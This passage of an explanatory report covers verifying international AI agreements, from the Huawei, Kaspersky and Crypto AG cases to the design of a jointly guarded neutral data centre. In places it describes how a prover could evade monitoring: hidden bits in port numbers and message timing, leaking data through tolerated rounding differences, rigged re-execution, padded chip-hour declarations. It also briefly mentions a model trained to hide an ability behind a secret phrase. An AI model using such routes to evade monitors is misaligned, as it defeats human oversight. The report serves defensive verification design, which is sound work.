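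Meyer (2020), in *The U.K. is finally banning Huawei’s 5G equipment*, instead described the decision as giving in to pressure from the United States and many Conservative members of parliament. The two explanations overlap, because the United States wanted Britain to drop Huawei and also imposed the sanctions that changed the facts on which British experts had based their advice.

The centre's findings did play a part. In its *Huawei Draft Designation Notice*, the UK government cited the board's reports of 2018, 2019 and 2020 as evidence of poor engineering, and said the sanctions had worsened its concerns. But much the same findings had led to a 35% limit in January, so they cannot explain the change to a ban in July. The board had no say in either decision.

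The government's treatment of broadband also suggests that the centre's findings did not drive its policy. The critical flaws of 2019 were in broadband equipment, so a policy driven by the findings would probably have set rules for broadband at least as strict as those for 5G. But the government did not order the equipment's removal. It advised fibre operators to stop buying from Huawei within two years, partly because it did not want them to depend on a single remaining supplier.

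American sanctions also disrupted the inspections. In 2019 the United States put Huawei's British subsidiary, which owned the centre, on its trade blacklist, so the centre had trouble getting some of its testing tools. In November 2020 Huawei and the NCSC moved the centre into a new company that was not on the list.

### Kaspersky moves to Zurich

The Russian company Kaspersky sells antivirus software, which has to inspect the files on a computer, can send suspicious ones to the company, and receives frequent updates. In September 2017 the US Department of Homeland Security ordered federal agencies to remove it. In October American newspapers reported that Russian spies had used the software to find secret files on the home computer of someone who worked for the National Security Agency. Kaspersky denied helping the spies. It said its software had collected the files because they contained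 hacking tools, and that the company had deleted them.

Kaspersky tried to reassure its customers by moving sensitive work to Switzerland. In November 2018 it began processing suspicious files from European users in Zurich, and later did the same for users in North America. It also opened a centre there where governments and business customers could read its source code, examine its updates, and rebuild the software to check that it matched the released version. In principle, this could show that the source code matched the product, which Huawei had struggled to do.

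In June 2024 the US Commerce Department nevertheless banned Kaspersky from selling its software in the United States, and from the end of September the company could no longer send updates to American customers. The department argued that the Russian government had power over Kaspersky and could make it hand over data, install malicious software or withhold updates. This argument did not rely on anyone having found a back door in the code. Kaspersky said it had offered to let a trusted third party verify its products, but the department concluded that no such measure would be enough.

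Visitors to Zurich could check Kaspersky's software as it stood that day, but not what the company would put in a later update if Moscow threatened its staff, many of whom still lived in Russia. The Commerce Department may have overestimated that danger, but code review could not have removed it. Moving servers to Zurich did not create a neutral checker, because Kaspersky still controlled them.

### Crypto AG and the uses of a neutral reputation

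Crypto AG, based near Zug in Switzerland, sold cipher machines to more than 100 governments, many of which trusted it partly because it was Swiss. In 1970 the CIA and the BND, West Germany's foreign intelligence service, secretly bought the company and had it sell many customers machines whose encryption the agencies could break. The BND sold its share in 1993, and the CIA kept control until 2018. Journalists from The Washington Post and the broadcasters ZDF and SRF revealed the full story in February 2020.

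A customer could hardly have discovered the trick by using the machine, because it still turned messages into apparent gibberish and a second machine with the right key still turned them back. The trick reduced the work an eavesdropper needed to do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a customer believes a spy must try 2⁸⁰ keys, but a hidden flaw reduces this to 2⁴⁰. At a billion keys a second, the full search would take about 38 million years, and the reduced one about 18 minutes.

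Some customers became suspicious. In 1992 Iran arrested one of the company's salesmen, Hans Bühler, and held him for nine months, though he knew nothing about the real owners. A later Swiss police investigation failed to identify them.

In November 2020, the Swiss parliament's Control Delegation, which supervises the intelligence services, reported that Switzerland's foreign intelligence service had known since 1993 that foreign agencies owned Crypto AG and that the company exported weak machines. The Swiss service later cooperated with the Americans and benefited from the arrangement. The government as a whole learned of this only in late 2019. The delegation held that the Swiss authorities shared political responsibility for what the company had done.

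The Soviet Union and China, which had the most to fear from American intelligence, never bought Crypto AG's machines, and they were right not to trust the company just because it was Swiss. Any rival offered a sealed facility in a neutral country today would have good reason to ask who designed the equipment, who really owns the suppliers, and what the host's intelligence service knows. For these questions, Switzerland's reputation for neutrality matters less than whether engineers from each side can take the equipment apart.

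### Faults and intentions

The Banbury centre was good at finding faults and getting Huawei to repair them. It also gave Britain an alternative to trusting Huawei or banning it. In 2012 a US congressional committee warned of the risks of using Huawei, and Australia kept the company out of its national broadband network, but Britain kept buying Huawei's equipment. Inspection probably helped make that politically acceptable, although British operators also had commercial reasons to buy it.

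The dispute, however, was about what Huawei might do in future. A Chinese law of 2017 requires organisations to support the state's intelligence work, and no inspection of existing code could show whether Huawei would obey a secret order during a crisis over Taiwan. The centre found many flaws, but neither that result nor a clean one could prove what Huawei intended. Huawei's supporters and opponents could therefore both accept the centre's reports and still disagree.

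A shared facility is better suited to checking claims about past events. Whether a particular training run used 2.8 million chip-hours has a definite answer that does not depend on a government's future intentions. A rival that received a convincing answer could still worry about the next run. It would then need another inspection, and would have to retain access despite whatever had caused the worry.

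## How a neutral data centre would check a claim

Harack and colleagues want rivals to be able to check a computation, such as the training run behind DeepSeek's price for V3, whereas the inspectors in Banbury examined a product. Their plan uses two data centres. The prover owns one and trains or runs its AI there. Both sides help to build and secure the other, a neutral data centre that checks records from the prover's site. Engineers from both sides inspect the hardware at both sites, and cameras and other sensors then monitor it for tampering. Each site also has a digital perimeter, a boundary that no data can cross unnoticed.

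Suppose a company claims that a training run took 2.8 million chip-hours and stayed within an agreed limit. The check would go like this:

1. During the run, equipment at the company's data centre turns the code, inputs and outputs into cryptographic commitments, short strings that fix the data without revealing it. The verifier receives these strings.
2. The company keeps the data itself.
3. When the time comes for a check, the company sends the data in encrypted form to the neutral centre, where only the computers can read it.
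4. The computers make the strings again from this data. If they match the ones the verifier already holds, the company has handed over the true record.
5. Test programs examine the record. Both sides have reviewed the programs, though each can keep some of its own material hidden.
6. Both sides receive the verdict, and nothing else leaves.
7. The centre erases the data in a way that both sides can confirm.

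The company has to finalise its record before it knows which parts the verifier will question. It also keeps its own hardware and data, which a government would accept more readily than moving all its AI work abroad.

Harack and colleagues describe a stricter version, in which equipment locks the company's results with two keys, one from each side. The company cannot open its finished model until the verifier completes the check and supplies the second key. A company that has spent months of chip time on a model would then answer the verifier's questions quickly. But the verifier could also withhold the key for reasons unrelated to the agreement, so a government would probably refuse this version for a military model.

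### Fixing data without showing it

A commitment usually relies on a hash function, a public procedure that turns data of any length into a short string. With the common function SHA-256, the word "hello" always gives a string that begins 2cf24dba, while "Hello" gives one that begins 185f8db3. Anyone can compute the string from the data, but nobody knows a practical way to recover the data from the string, or to find two different pieces of data with the same string.

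Suppose a company writes down on Monday that a run took 2.788 million chip-hours, and sends its rival only a hash of that number. On Friday the company reveals the number, and the rival hashes it and compares the two hashes. If the company has changed the number to 1.4 million, the hashes will not match.

In this version, the rival could find the answer on Monday by hashing every whole number up to 10,000, which would take well under a second. The company therefore adds a long random number to its message before hashing it, and reveals both on Friday.

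A commitment proves only that the company has not changed its record. If the company wrote a false number on Monday, the strings would still match on Friday. The equipment therefore has to make the commitments directly from the computation. Harack and colleagues suggest two ways to do this.

### Commitments from the chips

The quicker way is confidential computing, which Nvidia already offers on recent AI chips. Each chip signs reports with its own secret key. Anyone can check a signature, but only someone with the key can produce one. When the chip starts work, it hashes its loaded code and signs the hash, so a remote verifier can confirm that the agreed code is running. Encryption keeps the operator from reading the data while the code runs. The chip can also issue signed commitments to its inputs, its outputs and any code the prover wants to keep hidden.

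All of this depends on the key staying secret. A government that extracted it could use another machine to sign false reports. Harack and colleagues note that Nvidia did not design confidential computing on its Hopper chips to withstand sophisticated physical attacks. Even with it switched on, someone who measures a chip's power use a thousand times a second may be able to recover data from the chip.

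Guards from both sides would make such attacks harder at the neutral centre. The prover has the strongest motive to attack the chips, and at its own site it also has physical access to them. The plan can work without confidential computing at that site if other equipment makes the commitments.

### Commitments from the cables

The alternative is to record everything that passes through the prover's network. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose a device that would do this on every cable between a data centre and the outside world. The device would hash the traffic and send only the hashes to the verifier, while the prover would store the traffic.

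The prover has to be sure that the verifier's device is not leaking secrets. A glass splitter copies the light leaving the device, so the prover sees exactly what the verifier receives. The prover hashes its own copy of the traffic and compares the results. Both sides have to trust the splitter, but not each other's processors. The splitter can be as simple as two strands of glass fused together, and both sides can inspect it under a microscope.

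The prover might also hide messages in traffic that looks ordinary. For example, the sender of an internet connection can often choose its port number freely. By choosing between ports 5000 and 5001, the prover could send one secret bit per connection, or about 10 megabytes a day at 1,000 connections a second. The device replaces such numbers with random ones. To keep either side from controlling the random numbers, each side first commits to its own number, then both reveal their numbers and the device combines them. The device also releases data on a fixed schedule, because the gaps between messages could carry a code.

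The prover must later be able to find the data behind any hash. Suppose each hash covers 150 packets, and each packet carries one token of a chatbot's answer. If the first answer has 120 tokens and the second has 70, the first hash covers all of the first answer and the first 30 tokens of the second. If the verifier picks that hash, the prover has to supply both questions and those 150 tokens.

Hashing each packet separately would be unsafe. A language model may have a vocabulary of about 200,000 tokens, so if the rest of the packet were predictable, the verifier could recover the answers by hashing every possibility and looking for matches. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that one specialised chip working for a month could guess ordinary text up to about seven tokens long. They suggest sending at least ten tokens at a time or hashing many packets together.

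They also estimate that, for a centre with 100,000 chips, the prover would store about 1,260 petabytes (1.26 million terabytes) a year in a deliberately wasteful case. The disks would cost roughly €22.5 million, under 1% of the centre's cost.

A device at the edge of the building records only the data that enters and leaves, so the prover could still do secret work inside, though it would need some way to get the results out. To see the work itself, the verifier would need recorders on the much faster links between the chips, or another kind of check.

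### Re-running a sample

Even a complete record may describe a computation that never took place. Re-execution checks the record by repeating part of the work. For a chatbot, the centre gives the declared model the recorded question and compares its answer with the recorded one. For a training run, the centre starts from a saved snapshot of the weights, trains on the declared text for a short stretch, and compares the result with the next snapshot.

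Repeating everything would be too expensive, so the verifier chooses pieces at random. If a fraction *f* of the declared work is false and the centre re-runs *k* pieces, the chance that all of them are genuine is (1 − *f*)ᵏ. The chance of catching the falsehood is therefore:

1 − (1 − *f*)ᵏ

If 1% of the work is false and the centre re-runs 300 pieces, the chance is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* gives these figures:

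| Pieces re-run | Chance of catching 1% false work | Chance of catching 0.1% false work |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.4% | 9.5% |
| 300 | 95.1% | 25.9% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 63.2% |
| 3,000 | nearly 100% | 95.0% |

The number of pieces the verifier must re-run does not depend on how much work the prover declares, so sampling takes little computing. However, a centre with 100,000 chips provides 876 million chip-hours a year, and 1% of that would be enough for three training runs the size of V3. To have a 95% chance of catching a single hidden run of that size, the verifier would need to re-run nearly 1,000 pieces.

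The prover also has to decide how many snapshots of a training run to save. Suppose DeepSeek had saved 10,000 snapshots of V3 at 5 terabytes each. At the disk prices that Cankaya and colleagues use, storing them would cost about €900,000. Re-running 300 of the 10,000 stretches between snapshots would take 84,000 chip-hours, or 3% of the original run. With 100,000 snapshots, re-running 300 stretches would take a tenth as many chip-hours, but the disks would cost about €9 million, more than DeepSeek said the whole run cost.

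The formula assumes that re-running a false piece always exposes it. If this works only half the time, the verifier must check about twice as many pieces. The fast computer that re-runs the pieces at the centre might also be rigged to report a match without doing the work. *A system overview* proposes giving that computer only the inputs, while a small, simple computer that the verifier trusts holds the claimed output and makes the comparison.

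### Why honest runs can differ

Computers round as they add, so the order of the numbers can change the total. Suppose a machine keeps three digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds 100.4 to 100, and adding the second 0.4 gives 100 again. If it first adds 0.4 and 0.4 to get 0.8, the total is 100.8, which it rounds to 101.

An AI chip adds many numbers in parallel, and the order in which it adds them can slightly change the result. That order can depend on the type of chip or on how many requests it is handling. Badash, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) point out in *Hawkeye* that even the same hardware can produce different results if it schedules the work differently. When two next words are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one a language model chooses, and the rest of the answer may then differ too. An auditor who demanded an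 exact match would therefore accuse honest provers.

If the checks accept small differences, a cheating prover can use them to leak data. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that, even with good checks, the prover could hide about 0.1 bits in each token. A centre with 200,000 chips, each producing 2,000 tokens a second, could then leak 40 million bits a second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. This assumes that the centre runs at full capacity and that the prover controls every answer, but it is by far the largest leak they found. A prover that faked hardware failures could send out only about a thousand bits a day.

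A better remedy is to remove the differences. The prover would record the chip type, the exact weights, the software versions, how it divided the work among chips, and how many requests it processed together. The centre could then repeat the work on the same type of chip, or use software to imitate the original order of addition. *A system overview* describes software that does the latter for Qwen3 4B, a small language model, but is not yet efficient. According to Cankaya and colleagues, DeepSeek has published software that makes its large V4 model give identical results each time with little loss of speed. If others confirm this, the software would help solve one of the main problems in checking claims such as DeepSeek's.

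Hardware faults would still cause some mismatches. If each honest piece has a 0.1% chance of failing to match, a sample of 300 will produce at least one false alarm about 26% of the time. In the earlier game, a false-alarm rate that high would raise the detection rate needed to deter cheating from a third to about a half. Re-execution could meet that requirement, but few agreements would survive if a quarter of honest audits ended in an accusation. So the two sides would need to agree in advance how to investigate a mismatch before anyone called it cheating.

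### Secret tests and human judges

Once the centre has confirmed the record, it can test the model. Some of the test material, such as CAISI's PortBench questions, has to stay secret. At a neutral centre, CAISI could bring those questions and a Chinese developer could bring its weights, and neither would see the other's material. China could also run its own programs on the hidden questions to look for bias. Harack and colleagues expect these checks to be imperfect, but think they would make it much harder to rig an evaluation.

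A yes-or-no verdict can leak secrets if the verifier controls the question. A dishonest verifier could submit a program that outputs yes whenever a particular bit of the prover's data is 1. Copying V3 this way would take trillions of verdicts, but copying a 256-bit encryption key would take only 256. The prover therefore has to review the programs and limit the number of verdicts. The designers of the warhead instruments fixed their thresholds for the same reason.

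Software may not be able to judge everything, so Harack and colleagues consider having human assessors look at selected material inside the centre when an automatic test gives an ambiguous result. The prover would have to approve any material they saw. For each judgment, an assessor could send out a single bit, meaning compliant or not, perhaps by raising a flag visible to observers outside.

Assessors would remember what they had seen even if the centre erased its computers afterwards, so the paper suggests barring them from working for governments or leading AI companies for several years. In extreme cases, they might have to live in isolation for years, which the paper acknowledges would be unworkable in most situations. People also have trouble examining terabytes of data without software, so assessors would be most useful for short documents, such as a plan for how an army will use a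 model.

The verifier also needs proof that a computer has been erased. In one method, the verifier fills the machine's entire memory with random data and then asks for randomly chosen parts of it back. If the machine returns them correctly and quickly enough, it has no room left for hidden data. *A system overview* estimates that this would take tens of minutes for the working memory of a large group of chips, and hours for their disks. The verifier must also make sure that the machine is not fetching the answers from another computer nearby.

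### Other ways to arrange the check

*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft from the American research group Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposes putting the checking computers inside the prover's own data centre, so secret data never leaves the site, even in encrypted form. The prover, the verifier and a third party each supply a computer. All three computers examine the same data, and no result leaves the site unless they agree. The installation might fit in three racks.

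Checking a claim on computers from both sides resembles the OPCW's use of laboratories with conflicting loyalties, and has the same drawback: one dishonest computer can block the result. The verifier's machine can also pass the verifier one bit of information by deliberately disagreeing, so the two sides would have to limit how many failures they tolerate. Separate checking rooms would also give each side many more places to guard than a single neutral centre.

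*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, another MIRI report (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), examines how to show that a data centre has not carried out a forbidden training run. The operator would list everything its chips did, and a data centre trusted by both sides would re-run part of that work. The operator would then show that too few chip-hours remained for a violation. Scher and Thiergart call the trusted data centre "a tall order", but note that physical inspection could often replace technology that is not ready.

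A centre with 10,000 chips, for example, provides 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If the verifier can confirm 95% of them, 360,000 remain unexplained, far fewer than the 2.8 million in the V3 run. But after eight months the unexplained hours would add up to a run of that size. An operator could also exaggerate how long its honest work took. If a job needed 80 hours and the operator declared 100, it would have 20 hours to use in secret. Re-running the job to check its output would not reveal this, because the output would be correct. Verifiers therefore need a good estimate of how long each job should take.

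Scher and Thiergart also suggest limiting the connections between groups of chips. In their example, 128 chips can exchange data quickly with one another but only slowly with the rest of the centre. The slow connections are enough for a finished model to answer questions in text, but not for the groups to train a large model together. Inspectors could check the wiring without seeing any code.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the American think tank RAND, proposes six layers of verification, so that a failure in one does not ruin the whole system.

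| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips record what they do for confidential analysis | Governments may not trust the suppliers |
| Network taps | Devices copy the data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Physical sensors | Power meters and similar instruments show how much the chips are working, while trusted computers re-run samples | Several technical problems remain unsolved |
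| Whistleblowers | Staff report violations through a protected channel | Only loyal staff may know about a violation |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for contradictions | Staff may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Each government uses its own spies and surveillance | Other countries cannot easily check the findings |

If each layer had an independent 50% chance of catching a violation, all six together would catch it about 98% of the time. Real layers would be less independent. For example, the taps and the sensors both need a secure place to analyse what they collect, so a rival who broke into that place could defeat both. The three layers that depend on people are less certain, but governments could start using them soon.

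Zero-knowledge proofs may eventually make the neutral centre unnecessary, because they could confirm a model's answer without revealing its weights. *A system overview* describes a system that took 803 seconds on one chip to prove one pass of 2,048 tokens through a model with 13 billion parameters. At that speed, 300 proofs would take about 67 hours, which is manageable for a sample. But such proofs use whole numbers, so they don't yet reproduce the rounding in the original computation. The usual versions also reveal how the model's layers are arranged.

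### What engineers have built so far

Many of the parts needed for a neutral data centre exist. Companies sell chips with confidential computing, and the operator of the Frankfurt stock exchange has used 60 commercial devices to copy and timestamp its network traffic. Researchers at Rice University built a device that removes hidden messages from the headers and timing of fast network traffic. But its programmable chip would be hard to secure against a hostile government, and nobody has yet built a version with fixed circuits.

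The complete systems are at an earlier stage. Cankaya and colleagues had only a software simulation of part of their device. The simulation handled about 39 million bits a second, while a typical cable at the edge of a data centre carries 100 billion. They expect a small demonstration to take a few engineers a few months. Amodo has run early tests of memory wiping, in addition to its pilot of re-execution. *A system overview*, from 2026, still describes a first prototype of the whole design as a future step.

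Confidential evaluations of AI models have also begun. Harack and colleagues cite a practical example of a joint check using secure enclaves, which are protected areas inside processors. OpenMined, a group that develops privacy software, published the work in December 2024. Such an exercise can show that a developer and an outside evaluator can work together without exchanging everything they hold. It provides much less evidence about whether an enclave would survive an attack by a government with months to work on it.

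In 2025 Harack and colleagues judged that states could not yet verify compliance with rules on what data centres compute, but could probably do so after five years of serious effort. They thought construction of a neutral centre could plausibly start immediately, although nobody had published a reliable solution to its security problems.

### Claims the centre could not settle

A neutral centre can examine only the records it receives. A government could still train a model at an undeclared site, and re-running more samples from its declared sites would not reveal it.

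AI systems that use the internet are also hard to check. An agent may read a web page that changes an hour later, or send a request to a computer outside the monitored building. The centre could replay a recording of what the agent received, but could not repeat what happened on the other computer. Harack and colleagues do not consider their design enough by itself for such systems. This is a large gap because many AI products now spend much of their time using outside tools.

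A test may also measure the wrong thing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* distinguishes whether a model scored below a limit from whether that limit makes anyone safer. Even a perfectly run test would miss an ability that the developer had trained the model to hide unless the user enters a secret phrase. Scher and Thiergart warn that evaluation science is too young to establish many of the properties governments care about.

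Finally, the centre depends on commitments generated by equipment while the work was under way. Nobody outside DeepSeek is known to hold any for V3. If the company kept its snapshots, a neutral centre could re-run parts of the training to check whether they lead to the published model and measure roughly how many chip-hours that path requires. But it could not establish how many failed runs and experiments came before, because DeepSeek could leave them out of the records it supplied.

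## Who would build, guard and host a neutral data centre

To use the neutral data centre, a government or company would have to send encrypted copies of its secrets to a building that its rival also guards. It would first have to believe that the chips contained no hidden way to copy data, that the rival's engineers could never reach the machines alone, that the host country would not seize the building, and that only the verdict would leave it. The rival would have to believe that nobody had rigged the chips to let a cheat pass, and that its own secret test questions were safe. Under a mutual agreement, each side would have both sets of worries.

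If a government is 95% sure that each of five independent conditions holds, it is only about 77% sure that all five hold (0.95⁵).

### Operator, guards and host

Harack and colleagues want the centre to be neutral in three respects. A third country or an international institution would operate it. The two rivals would share physical control, so that in normal operation nothing could enter or leave unless both agreed. The host country would have no strong ties to either rival.

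In everyday use, "neutral" often refers only to the host. Earlier projects show how much that leaves out:

| Facility | Operator | Physical control | Host |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crypto AG | CIA and BND, secretly | The company | Switzerland |
| Kaspersky's centre in Zurich | Kaspersky | Kaspersky | Switzerland |
| Warning centre planned for Moscow | An American and a Russian head | Russian guards under both heads | Russia |
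| Neutral data centre | Third country or international institution | Both rivals | Third country |

The operator's nationality matters because governments have legal power over their companies abroad. The United States and China both have laws that make their companies hand over data wherever they store it, so an American cloud company could not be a neutral operator even in a neutral country. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) catalogued 775 data centre projects outside the United States. American companies operated 18% of the projects, which made up 48% of the total value. Among projects meant for AI, their share by value was 56%. Chinese companies operated 5% of all projects by value, which is probably an underestimate because China publishes little. The figures are rough, since more than half the projects had no identifiable operator.

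An international institution would avoid that problem, but it would still have to recruit engineers from somewhere, and UNSCOM's reliance on borrowed inspectors caused problems. Harack and colleagues take no position on whether AI agreements need such an institution, though they think institutions are most useful when three or more states have to cooperate.

### Joint control and the right to wipe

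The rivals would probably want a new building. An existing one would be quicker to occupy, but inspectors would have to check all of it, which could use up the time saved. They would also have to show that nobody had hidden a transmitter inside, which gets harder as transmitters get smaller.

Once the centre opened, routine maintenance would be the main difficulty. AI chips often fail, and every repair gives someone a reason to open a machine. Harack and colleagues suggest that inspectors watch such repairs, but leave open how much this would slow the work.

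They also suggest that each side keep the right to wipe or destroy every data storage device without asking the other, in case someone attacks the building. Doing so would do little harm at a centre used only for checking, because the prover would still have its original data and the verifier would still have its commitments, so they could repeat the check.

A cheat could misuse this right by wiping the machines just before the verdict and blaming a security alarm. The agreement would therefore need a deadline for rerunning an interrupted check and a rule for when repeated wipes count as a refusal to be inspected.

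A neutral data centre would be harder to secure than an ordinary one, because two hostile intelligence services would have permission to send people inside. Harack and colleagues cite 2024 research which found that few institutions, if any, could withstand a sustained attack by the most capable states. One defence is to keep the centre off all outside networks. Another is to publish the designs and pay large rewards to anyone who finds a flaw, since even American and Chinese engineers working together might miss something.

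### What the host could do

An embassy is a building that one state controls on another country's land. That state's guards defend it, and the host's police may not enter without permission. Harack and colleagues think a data centre could have similar protection, but they assume that the host could always take it by force. In 1979 Iranian students occupied the American embassy in Tehran, and Iran's government supported them despite its duty to protect the embassy.

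A host could also turn away staff and equipment, or monitor signals coming from the building. Engineers could make seizure less attractive by designing the machines to stop working if anyone removed them, much as coded locks prevent unauthorised people from using nuclear weapons.

Building several centres in different countries would keep any one host from demanding concessions by threatening to close its site. But secrets could then leak from more places. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each site has a 10% chance of being out of action and a 2% chance of leaking in a given year, and that these events are independent. With three sites, the chance that all are out of action falls to 0.1%, but the chance of at least one leak rises to about 6%. The rivals could reduce the risk of leaks by using one site at a time and keeping the others empty in reserve, though they would still have to guard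 the empty sites.

### Compute as a pledge

Harack and colleagues also describe much larger neutral centres, where states would train and run their AI as well as check it. Secret data would never have to leave the building for a check, and inspectors would have fewer sites to watch. The computing power would also serve as collateral, because a state that left the agreement would lose whatever it had placed there. Rival states could start small and add chips in equal steps as they gained confidence.

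The earlier game can show how much a pledge would help. A cheat who was caught scored 1 point instead of 4. Suppose the cheat also loses computing power worth *c* points. With no false alarms, the average payoff from cheating is now:

*p* × (1 − *c*) + (1 − *p*) × 4 = 4 − (3 + *c*)*p*

Restraint scores 3 points, so it is the better choice when *p* is greater than 1 ÷ (3 + *c*). A pledge worth 1 point lowers the required detection rate from 33% to 25%, and one worth 3 points lowers it to 17%. If racing alone scores 10 points instead of 4, even a pledge worth 5 points lowers the required rate only from 78% to 50%.

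A pledge also makes false alarms more harmful, because an honest state could lose its chips after a mistaken accusation. With false alarms at 10% and a pledge worth 3 points, a state would sign only if the security loss from inspection, *s*, were below 1.5 points, compared with 1.8 without the pledge.

If the centre closed when the agreement collapsed, both sides would lose their chips, including a side that had kept to the agreement. To return that side's chips and keep the cheat's, the operator would have to decide who had broken the agreement. Judgements of this kind drew the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons into its disputes over Syria.

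The two governments would also have to agree on how many chips each would contribute. Richardson and colleagues cite an estimate that the United States has 54% of the world's computing capacity. If each side contributed the same number of chips, China would probably give up a larger share of its total. If each contributed the same share, far more American chips would sit in a building that Chinese guards helped to control, even though American export rules are meant to keep the best chips away from China.

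Pledges also make it harder to choose a host. Harack and colleagues expect a neutral centre to give its host little power, which is reasonable for a small centre used only for checks. But Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) warns that countries hosting a large part of America's AI computing could gain influence over American decisions, because moving it would be so expensive. Since a pledge has to be large to deter cheating, it would also give the host more bargaining power.

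### Chips that nobody can fully inspect

Taiwan's TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board. American companies, above all Nvidia, design most of them. A neutral centre equipped with the best chips would therefore depend on one side's supply chain, and China would have to consider whether American intelligence had tampered with the design.

Chinese engineers could not settle this by examining a finished chip. It has tens of billions of transistors in dozens of layers, and Harack and colleagues know of no way to image them all without destroying it. In theory, engineers could photograph the top layer with a scanning microscope, strip it off and photograph the next, but this may not work. If it did, they would have destroyed the chip they checked, and they could not prove that the others were identical to it.

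Whether sampling helps depends on how many altered chips an attacker needs. If someone altered 1% of a very large batch, inspectors would probably find an altered chip by destroying 300 at random. If an attacker needed only one altered chip in a batch of 1,000, inspectors would have to destroy 500 for an even chance of finding it. One could be enough, since chips in a group share data and the altered chip might have access to much of it.

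Inspectors from both sides could instead watch the chips being designed and made. Nvidia and TSMC would object, because their methods are among their most valuable secrets, and their governments would probably support them. Someone would also have to guard the chips on the way from the factory to the centre.

Some engineers hope to build verification into future AI chips, so that a chip can prove what it has computed. Estimates collected by the UN board for a version that rival states could use range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility". The estimates probably vary partly because people made different assumptions about the attacker. A feature that stops a company from cheating may fail against a government that can take chips apart in a laboratory. Even if the optimistic estimate is right, verification would have to wait until new chips had replaced enough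 of the old ones.

Scher and Thiergart doubt that the security features of existing AI chips would withstand an attack by a well-equipped state. They list mutually trusted data centres among the projects that governments would have to start early, because most of the methods they studied need years of research.

Simpler chips offer a way around part of the problem. Engineers can image a chip that has a single layer and large components, and most older designs are less tightly packed than modern ones. The two sides could jointly make such chips and use them to monitor a sealed enclosure around the AI chips. A flaw hidden in an AI chip could still corrupt a result, but it would have to get secrets past the simpler chips at the boundary to leak them. To catch corrupted results, the centre could repeat part of the work on chips from another manufacturer, allowing for differences in rounding.

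The drawback is that simple chips are too slow to handle the traffic between the fastest AI chips, so they would have to monitor the connections around a whole group instead of those inside it. Scher and Thiergart favour a related design, in which a secure processor watches each AI chip and an enclosure destroys the chip if anyone tampers with it. In November 2024 they thought that engineers could probably design and test one version in less than two years, then add it to existing chips. They were much less optimistic about existing security features. Even if the new design passed its test, engineers with a government's resources would still have to try to break it.

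Each side would want to be the last to inspect these devices, as the owners and inspectors of warheads did. Harack and colleagues propose a shared workshop where engineers from both countries would test the equipment together, so that neither side had the equipment to itself before installation. A workshop for simple devices would be a smaller project than a data centre and would usefully test whether the two governments could run a facility together.

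### Switzerland after the neutrality vote

Switzerland has been neutral for two centuries and hosts many international organisations, but its neutrality is now in dispute. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Switzerland adopted most of the European Union's sanctions, as the Swiss Federal Council's *Neutrality Initiative* confirms. Opponents at home, led by the politician Christoph Blocher, said this broke with neutrality and proposed a constitutional amendment that would have barred most sanctions on countries at war unless the UN had approved them. Russia agreed with them and urged Swiss voters to support the amendment, according to The Straits Times' *Swiss voters reject bid to enshrine stricter neutrality by big margin*.

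On 27 September 2026, every Swiss canton and 70.1% of voters rejected an initiative to tighten the country's constitutional neutrality, according to Le News' *Swiss voters decisively reject initiatives on neutrality and food security* (2026). Xinhua's *Swiss voters reject initiative to tighten constitutional neutrality* (2026) reported that the foreign minister, Ignazio Cassis, said Switzerland remained neutral and would continue to decide on sanctions case by case.

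That flexibility would matter to Beijing because, if China attacked Taiwan, Switzerland could join European sanctions against it while Chinese secrets and perhaps Chinese chips were on Swiss soil. No policy on sanctions would look neutral to both Beijing and Washington in such a war. The amendment would have made Switzerland more predictable for China, but Washington might then have objected to a host that could not join its sanctions.

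Jean-Marc Rickli of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy also says it is becoming harder for Switzerland to keep an equal distance from Washington and Beijing (Ibrahim 2026, *Caught between the US and China, can Switzerland stay neutral*). In ČT24's Czech translation of the article, *Švýcarsko mezi USA a Čínou*, Marco Roscini of the University of Westminster says that if the United States and China went to war, Switzerland would have to take feasible measures to stop either from using computers on its territory for hostile acts against the other. This rule should cause few problems for a small centre that only checked claims, but at a large one Switzerland might have to shut both countries out of their own chips.

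Switzerland also depends heavily on American technology. About 75% of Swiss companies mainly use AI platforms such as ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot, and the government relies on Microsoft's software, according to Swissinfo's *Suíça busca autonomia digital frente às “big techs” de IA*. The head of the Swiss army has warned that this endangers national security. The Cloud Act, an American law, lets US authorities demand data that American providers store in Switzerland, as Sommer points out in *How Switzerland can move towards an independent digital future*. Sommer, who writes for a group campaigning for digital independence, also says Washington used Switzerland's dependence in tariff talks to make it promise not to tax digital services.

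A data centre with its own operator and equipment would not have to use Microsoft's cloud. But Chinese officials could reasonably ask whether Switzerland would resist American pressure over the centre after giving way on taxes. The United States could also apply pressure through the supply of chips. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration announced limits on AI chip exports that would have affected Switzerland, as Swissinfo's *Switzerland caught in middle of US-China race for AI dominance* reported. The Trump administration dropped the rule that May.

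Switzerland could at least find the engineers for a neutral data centre. It has more than 110 AI researchers and inventors per 100,000 people, the highest rate in the world, according to Swissinfo's *In AI arms race, Swiss neutrality is double-edged sword*. But many of the likely recruits work for American companies. Google's largest engineering centre outside the United States is in Zurich, and OpenAI and Anthropic have expanded there too.

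Not all of Switzerland's ties are with the United States. It uses Huawei's telecoms equipment, which would be hard to replace, and several public bodies, including the army, have decided against using software from the American company Palantir. The government has helped pay for a Swiss supercomputer, Alps, and an open language model, Apertus. These projects give the country some expertise of its own, but not a supply of chips.

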